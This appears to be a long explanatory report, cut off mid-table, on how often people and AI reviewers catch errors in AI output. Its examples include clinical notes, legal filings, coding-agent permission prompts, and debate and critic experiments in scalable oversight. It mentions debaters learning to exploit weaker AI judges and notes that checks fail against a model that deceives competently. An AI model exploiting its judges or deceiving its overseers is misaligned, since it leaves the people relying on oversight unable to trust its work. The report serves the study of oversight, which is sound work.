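*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026) cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in context, which prompts the reviewer to check it. Language model errors usually appear in fluent sentences, so this result may not carry over to the notes that AI scribes now write.

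A pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York suggests the opposite. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the hospital tried AI-drafted summaries for 100 admissions. Residents (doctors in training) changed a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed them flagged more inaccuracies in the AI's. The residents may have trusted polished text too readily. However, the amount of editing doesn't show which errors they noticed, and they may also have had less awkward wording to fix.

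Research on AI-drafted replies to patients has the same weakness. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, which mostly rated the drafts' quality, counted how often clinicians used them, or measured how much clinicians changed them. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started 58% of them from the AI's draft. In fewer than half of those, they kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. The amount of rewriting doesn't show whether clinicians caught errors, because a clinician can rewrite a whole message in a warmer tone and leave a wrong dose in it.

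### Wrong statements and omissions scored separately

Testing whether people are worse at catching omissions than wrong statements requires planting both in similar drafts and counting how many of each reviewers find. Very few studies have done this with people. The clearest example is still a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, in which physicians caught omissions and wrong statements at roughly the same rate.

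One study can't settle whether omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. People could catch both at equal rates if the study paired conspicuous omissions with subtle wrong statements, while subtle omissions and conspicuous wrong statements could produce a large gap. Like other researchers, O'Kane and colleagues write that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, but the claim still lacks a good measurement.

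In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries and mark what was missing. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, where most people who approve a summary aren't specifically looking for omissions.

The figure could also be too low, because a language model decided which sentences counted as omissions. When two clinicians labelled omissions independently, they agreed with each other only moderately more than with the model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score for one set of hospital records was 0.85 between the clinicians and 0.80 between clinician and model. For a set of recorded consultations, the scores were 0.72 and 0.66. The reviewers may therefore have seen some of the details they "missed" and considered them unimportant.

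AI reviewers are much better at catching errors than at filling in omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave language models lists of correct answers to short vocabulary questions. Some lists had two wrong answers added, and others had two correct ones removed. The models caught 71 to 86% of the wrong answers but restored only 10 to 15% of the missing ones. Restoring an answer requires the reviewer to come up with it, rather than just judge what is on the page. Researchers could run almost the same experiment with people.

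Physicians may do better than the models because they know what a medical note normally contains. A physician who expects every summary to have a line about allergies can notice when it is missing without reading the record. If that explains the result of Biro and colleagues, physicians should catch missing allergies far more often than missing details with no standard place in a note, such as a patient's remark that a tablet makes them dizzy. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

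Hallucinations and omissions would not be equally important even if reviewers caught the same share of each. According to O'Kane and colleagues, audits of AI-drafted notes found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. Of these errors, 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Multiplying these rates gives 6.5 serious hallucinations per 1,000 note sentences and 5.8 serious omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. Serious omissions would still outnumber serious hallucinations whenever a transcript has at least 12% more sentences than its note.

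### How the experiments compare

| | Reviewers | Outputs with an error | What reviewers knew | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | 67%, half of them silent | The tests covered only basic functionality | 39% of silent defects |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 technology employees | 67% | Any answer might be wrong | 39–65%, depending on the summary |
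| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology employees | 50% | Any answer might be wrong | 54% with either interface |
| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians | Not comparable | Their task was to mark omissions | 50% of omissions |

The similarity of these catch rates across such different tasks is probably a coincidence. In the programming study alone, the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so slightly different errors could have produced a very different overall rate. Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy than the overall rates.

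Errors were also much more common in these experiments than in a good assistant's work. The odds that a Boston radiologist would catch a cancer were about a third as high when 1% of cases had cancer as when 50% did. If rarity reduced the odds by the same proportion for reviewers of agents' answers, their catch rate would fall from 54% to about 27%. This estimate is rough because the clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways.

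The stakes were low in all of these experiments, and one programmer said they would have checked more if the task had mattered, so the experiments may understate how many errors people catch at work. But the Boston radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where real patients were at risk, than in the laboratory. Taking part in an experiment on checking reminds people to check, and reviewers at work don't get that reminder.

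## Surveys, usage records and case reports on checking in practice

Outside an experiment, people's ability to catch errors in AI output matters only if they choose to check it. Surveys record how often people say they check, and usage records and court decisions give some idea of how often they actually do.

### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). The sample was chosen to match the population on age, gender, race, region and income. About 950 of them used generative AI. The researchers asked them in an open question whether they checked its results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

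People meant different things by checking. A quarter described comparing the results with other sources, usually through a search engine or a website. Others read the output through for relevance, grammar or tone, which wouldn't reveal a plausible factual error. (Some people who compare sources may not have mentioned it, so the true share could be higher than a quarter.)

About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when an output contains only errors that are hard to spot. Someone who checks this way would not have suspected the penicillin summary.

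Respondents who don't check gave reasons that fit the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant things. Others thought checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, like the respondent who wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick". Some had checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the results, so how well-founded their trust is depends on how good those early checks were.

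The 75% is a share of people, not outputs, and a person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say "sometimes". People may also exaggerate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible. The survey responses are now a year and a half old, and models have improved a lot since then, so people may well check less now.

### How often people open the sources

Browsing records avoid the exaggeration that can affect survey answers. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to have their devices monitored. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that appears above the ordinary results and links to its sources. People clicked on one of those sources in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview.

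They also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was an Overview (8% of visits, versus 15% without one) and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% versus 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and individual habits, but the study can't show that the summaries caused them.

People may check more or less than 1% of AI answers, because some who click on a source only want to read more, while others check by opening an ordinary result or searching again. The researchers recorded only the next page each person visited and only the first three sources in each Overview. They collected the search pages in April, so some people may have seen a different summary in March. Many searches, such as one for an actor's age, hardly need checking. Still, the doctor who followed all twelve links in the penicillin summary checked far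 more thoroughly than the typical reader of an AI answer.

Survey data from the research firm GWI seem to contradict these records, but the figures are again shares of people. According to Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior*, 50% of people who use AI search every day click through to a cited source, compared with 14% of those who use it least.

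The 647 people who made the Google searches in Chapekis and colleagues' study saw about 25 Overviews each that month, on average. If each Overview had a 1% chance of leading to a click, the share of people who clicked at least once would be

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%.

If users clicked on a source in 1% of the Overviews they saw, about half of them would have clicked at least once after about 70 Overviews. People who rarely click on sources may therefore still say in a survey that they do.

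### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents can delete files or send data elsewhere, so many ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The company thinks many people approve requests without reading them, and its engineers refer to "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

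A high approval rate can't establish this by itself, because most requests probably deserve approval. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, and compare two invented users:

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected (of 10) | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless requests rejected (of 990) | 20 | 30 |
| Share of all requests approved | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 0% |

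A careful user might reject a harmless request because it is unnecessary or because there is a better way to do the job. Unless more than 3% of requests were dangerous, a 97% approval rate would not prove that users let dangerous requests through.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, and takes this as a sign that they look at plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with as a matter of taste. The rejection rate doesn't show how many bad plans they catch.

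Users' settings are better evidence that they don't review each command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. The 97% figure covers only the requests that users still see.

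Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. This is a seeded error, which researchers insert to see whether people find it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, although all they had to do was read it.

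The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit could explain the drop. So could the prevalence effect, since nearly all the earlier requests were presumably harmless. Part of the drop may also be a selection effect, because testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been the most likely to reach 50.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers would probably be more careful at work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers catch in their own projects, though it does show that people can approve request after request with very little scrutiny.

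Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier blocks risky commands. In the same test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and let through only six that a tester had caught. The gap between the classifier and the testers is large enough to be hard to dismiss, even though Anthropic was promoting its own product. But a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers.

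The company also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these percentages are not the rates of serious harm in ordinary use.

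Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its experiment had just shown how little people catch. The advice may be right, because people might read requests more carefully when they get a few important ones than when they get hundreds of trivial ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

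### Court filings with invented citations

In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Such errors are among the easiest to check for. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free website where anyone can enter a citation and see whether the case exists. A related service for developers checks every citation in a brief at once, against more than 18 million citations in its records.

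People have nevertheless kept citing invented cases in court filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such material had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate UK tracker, described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

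Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in *Payne v. State* as having used AI, and the Georgia Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order in May 2026. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

Output from specialist tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33%.

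### What the database can't count

With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the filer must have missed the error and somebody else must have caught it. The database leaves out invented citations that lawyers removed before filing and ones that nobody noticed.

Charlotin's database of court cases involving invented citations can't give a catch rate, because it doesn't include the ones filers caught before filing. Suppose, for simplicity, that courts notice every invented citation that reaches them. If filers catch half of the drafts that contain one, 2,334 cases imply about 4,700 such drafts. If they catch 99%, the total is about 233,000. Charlotin says there are not "that many cases, all things considered", which may be true as a share of all filings. But the database does show more than 2,000 failures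 of a check that takes seconds, among people who risk a fine or their reputation.

The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes this mainly to better AI models and tools. If that is right, the fall is weak evidence that people are checking more.

Part of the fall may also be due to delays in finding cases. The four quarters add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at only 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older cases since then, so the figures for recent quarters will probably rise too.

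*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, so its findings don't depend on someone complaining. It conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. This audit, too, can't count the references that researchers corrected before submission.

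### Errors that a citation lookup misses

The easiest check is whether a cited case exists. Hicks notes that catching a real case cited for something it doesn't say requires reading the case carefully. AI-written briefs also sometimes drop strong arguments from earlier filings, and only a lawyer who knows the client and their case is likely to notice. No citation tool can find such an omission, and a court may have no reason to mention it in a decision. Invented cases could therefore become rarer while these other errors remain just as common.

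Lawyers have missed errors in their briefs even after being told the briefs contained some. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants reported invented quotations and false descriptions of cases in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. Mike Masnick of Techdirt reported in June 2026 that lawyers in another dispute, caught citing fake cases, filed a corrected brief with more of them.

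Writers picked out these two cases as striking, so they don't show how often corrections fail. But the Delaware lawyer repaired the most obvious fault and kept the rest, which is what makes satisfaction of search dangerous for reviewers of AI output.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a stock market listing, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024 (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*).

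The company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution, and the definition affects the figure. Redwood Research's earlier analysis, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code (code that engineers had accepted into the company's shared codebase). The share was probably closer to 90% if scripts run only once also counted.

The growth figures may not be comparable with each other either. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A rise from 8 to 45 times within months could mean that output jumped, the company changed what it counted, or both.

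According to The Decoder, Anthropic said the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The volume still matters for review, even if much of the code is padding, because a reviewer has to read the padding to know it is harmless.

WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers still review the generated changes and decide what to merge. But they can't be reading all of it as closely as before. If an engineer spent a fifth of the working day on review in 2024 and spends four-fifths on it now, review time has risen 4-fold while the amount of code has risen 45-fold, so each line gets about an eleventh of the review time it used to get. Some of that code may never reach a live system, and AI reviewers and automated tests can take over part of the work.

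Less attention per line need not mean more defects if Claude makes far fewer mistakes than the engineers did. Even if Claude's code had a tenth as many defects per line and reviewers still caught the same share of them, they would miss 4.5 times as many defects in 45 times as much code.

Determining whether review has kept up would take data on how long engineers spend on each change, how much of it they read, and how many defects they let through, which volume figures don't provide. Bugs found after release are the closest equivalent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Counts of both leave out whatever has not yet caused trouble.

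## Experiments on overseeing models that outperform the checker

The doctor with the penicillin summary could have written it, given an hour with the record. With more advanced AI systems, the checker may have to judge answers that they could not have produced and lack the knowledge to assess. Methods meant to make this possible are usually called scalable oversight.

Such methods are hard to test because experimenters can't tell whether the oversight worked if nobody knows the right answer. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The experimenters pick a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get correct answers out of the model without expert help. The experimenters then use experts or an answer key to measure how often the participants succeeded.

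### People with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simple experiment of this kind. Participants chatted with an AI assistant, now long outdated, while answering multiple-choice questions with four options. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each, too little to read the story.

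| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (estimates, no time limit) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. They had worked out ways to test the model, such as resetting the conversation and asking again, turning each option into a true-or-false question, or asking for a quotation they could look up in the story.

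The results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best of the five participants on each task. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, so they didn't fit a design in which the model knows more than the person. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question and could learn from it which tactics worked, but nobody overseeing a superior system would have that feedback. When the participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

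Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results. Participants sent the model fewer messages on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6), and a second set of data showed the same pattern. Perhaps people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. (Hard questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model was useless.)

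A rough calculation supports the simpler explanation. Someone who scores 57% on four-option questions, guessing when they don't know, knows the answer to about 43% of them. Asked directly, the model was also right 57% of the time. If it did equally well on the questions the person didn't know, accepting its answer to those would give a total of

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%,

which is what the participants scored. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, less than the 77% they achieved. There, people may have gained something from checking, since a quotation is quick to find in a text.

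People who choose which of a model's answers to accept can be more accurate than the model alone only while they have knowledge that the model lacks.

### Checking compared with simply deferring

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions on subjects that participants were unlikely to know anything about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people recruited online answered one two-option question on each subject, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. They typically spent about seven minutes per question and could not use the web. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

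| Correct answers | Model right (576 cases) | Model wrong (192 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | – | – | 55% |
| Participants after talking to the model | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Someone who accepts every model answer | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Participants overruled 72 of the model's wrong answers, but also about 103 of its right ones. On the questions the model got wrong, they did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. Talking to the model raised their accuracy by 16 points, but they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

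If we count overruling the model as flagging an error, their detection accuracy (d′) was about 0.6, compared with about 1.8 for the Boston radiologists who read mammograms in the laboratory.

Checking can be worthwhile even when it scores lower than always deferring to the AI, because someone who always defers catches no errors. The participants' checking would have been worth it if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one (103 / 72). With only two options, the two errors are equally bad, because rejecting the right answer means choosing the wrong one. But a doctor who doubts an AI's advice can ask a colleague, so rejecting right advice doesn't have to mean acting on wrong advice.

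Not all 72 corrections came from good questioning. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers prepared the question. In 12 others, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In the other 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives competently.

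Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. The researchers hoped this would counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. These participants scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement. But they were clearly more accurate when the model was wrong, and not measurably less accurate when it was right. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, though it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

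### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Seven minutes with only the model to consult gave participants little chance to check its answers. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and its reasoning. They then had about 20 minutes to research the question online.

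They scored 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer, despite doing roughly 1,700 hours of research in total (assuming they kept to the suggested time).

The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, though the increase was smaller when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. An argument with a false conclusion can contain many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them may feel that they have tested the conclusion. The effect persisted among the 39 people in the second of the study's two waves, even though they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

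Ten other people answered the same questions using the web but no AI. Their average was almost the same, at 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may bring the scores of both weak and strong researchers closer to the AI's own accuracy, but this is uncertain because the group without AI was small and not part of the randomised comparison.

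Half of the 106 also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The researchers had told it to cover anything important the answer left out, so this partly tested whether a model can point people to its own omissions. Experts judged 28 of the 72 questions about the 12 wrong answers likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, including at least one for each answer. People who received the questions still did no better than those without them when the model was wrong, and in the first wave they did slightly worse overall (72% versus 74%). A useful question may not help much when it comes with several useless ones and the reader can't tell them apart.

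### Critics and debaters

A second model used as a critic can flag a specific possible error, such as a program failing when the input is an empty list. The checker can then test that input instead of searching for unknown errors.

In the version of debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

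Early results were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Short debates did not help people answer hard questions about stories. Later debates beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence rather than from exposing bad arguments.

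A larger test with a recent model had more favourable results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, or questioned a single copy that defended one of them.

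| Correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but this group started below chance. If its members had just doubted their first answers and guessed, they would have improved to 50%. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or AI models. Across all three groups, about 48% were right before the debate and 59% after it (a rough calculation from the study's percentages). This pooled gain is smaller but more trustworthy because it comes from more than 300 people. Debate seems to have helped, but about four in ten people still chose the false statement after reading a capable model's case for the true one.

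People's confidence after a debate also helped indicate whether they were right, unlike the confidence of the programmers who missed silent defects. When participants rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat if the consultant has to defend a false answer half the time. An ordinary assistant gives the answer it rates best and is usually right. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern frontier model that chose its own answer. The experiment by Carro and colleagues isn't such a test, because it assigned the consultant a side.

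### When the critic is wrong

Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison, though their judges were AI models. One model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. A single critique produced most of the benefit, and letting the two models argue further added no measurable improvement.

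The critic made no difference in the other two combinations, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answer themselves far less often once they had a critic's opinion, which they treated as evidence. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the drop in checking resembles what happened to people who had reliable marks in the search for letters.

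A persuasive opponent can also talk a judge out of the right answer. Carro and colleagues tested several AI judges without first giving them mistaken beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (a drop that chance could explain), and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. When a judge is already right on most questions, a debate can overturn more correct answers than it can fix wrong ones.

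False objections become a bigger problem as the system under review improves. Suppose a critic detects 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of sound outputs.

| Outputs with an error, of 1,000 | Correct objections | False objections | Share of objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |

These rates are invented. Even in the last row, the critic saves a lot of work, because the person has about 51 objections to check instead of 1,000 outputs. But nearly all of those objections are false, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that people would start to dismiss the correct ones too. People are also unlikely to look closely at the outputs without an objection, which include the errors the critic missed.

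### Do critics raise omissions?

An opponent should be good at pointing out omissions because it has a reason to mention whatever the other side left out. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in an earlier consultancy experiment with people happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with access to the same text could have quoted that evidence. In the penicillin case, an opponent that had read the whole record could point the doctor to the allergy note.

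The debate experiments record which of two answers a judge picks, not how many omissions the debaters raise or miss. If neither debater notices a fact, the judge never hears of it, and two copies of the same model probably overlook many of the same things. AI models were also poor at restoring missing items in the earlier vocabulary test.

Summaries are also hard to critique because every summary leaves out most of the record, so a critic can always find an omission to report. A doctor can easily dismiss a false objection to a statement by checking the source, but to dismiss an objection about an omission, the doctor has to decide that the missing detail doesn't matter. A critic that reported every omission would make the allergy hard to find among trivial details, but to report only the important ones, it would have to make the same judgement that the assistant got wrong.

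Training a model on human approval can make people approve of its work more often without making more of that work correct. This applies to critics as much as to assistants. Carro and colleagues cite one debate study in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge and another in which debate training reduced such exploitation.

### AI reviewers of AI drafts

Developers can also have an AI system do the checking. According to Ding and colleagues, the makers of a chemistry agent reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably tell the agent's correct results from flawed ones. Current models are far better, and Lijo's October 2026 experiment used one of them as a reviewer.

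The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, taken from company filings published after its training data ended. Lijo inserted one wrong figure into some of the briefs, such as a number from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and Lijo recorded every lookup. The reviewer caught 32% of the wrong figures with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every figure in the brief.

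The reviewer let 9 of 12 wrong figures through when Lijo understated the drafting model's error rate. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped, since the reviewer still let 7 of 12 through. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

The reviewer corrected the figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. The 16 errors it missed in this part of the experiment were all ones it had never looked for. Radiologists, by contrast, often look straight at an abnormality and fail to report it. If AI reviewers generally behave like this one, a log of what they opened would be much better evidence of a proper check than a similar log for a person.

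But the task was unusually suited to complete checking. Every brief had the same nine figures, so the review always had a clear endpoint and nothing could be missing. The experiment also tested only one reviewer model, and the errors were artificial. When Lijo looked for natural errors, the drafting model had made none in 140 briefs.

An AI reviewer may also favour work like its own. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time but were biased towards longer answers and towards their own. Those models are now old, but a reviewer with the same bias could approve a weak draft even after reading all of it. It might be especially likely to miss an omission if it would have left out the same thing.

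Adding more copies of the same reviewer is unlikely to solve this. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges, some primed with mistaken beliefs, discuss a debate before giving their final answers. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. With models from several companies, it rose from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so the benefit may not come from the different models alone.

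## Tests of methods for improving checking

Checklists did not reduce radiologists' misses, and critique models helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors. Other methods include changing when people see a machine's advice, planting known errors to measure how many of them people catch, searching finished work for omissions, and having a rule-based program do part of the checking.

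### When and how advice appears

People who see marks on an image tend to neglect the rest of it, so it might help to let them search before the marks appear. Kunar (2022) tested this in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* with students who had no medical training. They looked at 1,000 mammograms at a time, including 100 into which Kunar had pasted a cancer. A simulated program marked 60 of the cancers correctly, put the mark in the wrong place for 20 and marked nothing for the other 20. It also marked a quarter of the normal images.

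In both experiments, students either saw the marks at once or gave a first answer without them. After that answer, students in the first experiment saw the marks only if they asked for them, while students in the second saw them on every image.

| When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | Normal images called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: at once | 26% | 30% |
| First experiment: on request | 32% | 17% |
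| Second experiment: at once | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second experiment: after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Students asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer, so they missed many correct marks but also avoided many false ones. When they asked and got a false mark, they raised more false alarms than students who saw the marks at once. Their lower overall false-alarm rate seems to come from seeing fewer marks rather than from judging them better.

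Showing the marks at once led to about 6 more detected cancers and 117 more false alarms per 1,000 images, or about 20 false alarms for each additional cancer detected. In screening, where about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, the same rates would mean more than 400 false alarms for each additional cancer detected.

Reading unaided first looks better, because it reduced misses without adding false alarms. Kunar recommends it as the default, and US regulators already require it for this kind of software. But the reduction in misses came from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. The difference was not significant for cancers without any mark, which are closest to the penicillin case. Students also missed more of the correctly marked cancers when the marks came later (11% versus 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

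Even the improvement on misplaced marks is hard to interpret. Students spent about 1.3 seconds on their first answer and half a second on the second, so they can't have searched the image again very carefully. Kunar suggests that they took the mark as a sign that they had overlooked something. They only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where, so a student who trusted a misplaced mark was scored as correct even though the cancer was somewhere else. However, students who trusted marks more should also have raised more false alarms on normal images, and they didn't. Kunar calls this combination of results puzzling.

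Readers may also search less carefully if they know that the marks will follow. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image when they expected marks than when they had no software. Kunar's results can't confirm this effect or rule it out, because every student had marks in every condition.

A doctor who read the record unaided before opening an AI summary would use up the time the summary was supposed to save. Looking up only the most dangerous items first, such as allergies, would take less time.

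The wording of advice matters too. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks with a message beside the image. They divided 152 students into four groups, and each student looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The simulated program flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the normal images.

| Group | Message on flagged images | Message on all other images |
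|---|---|---|
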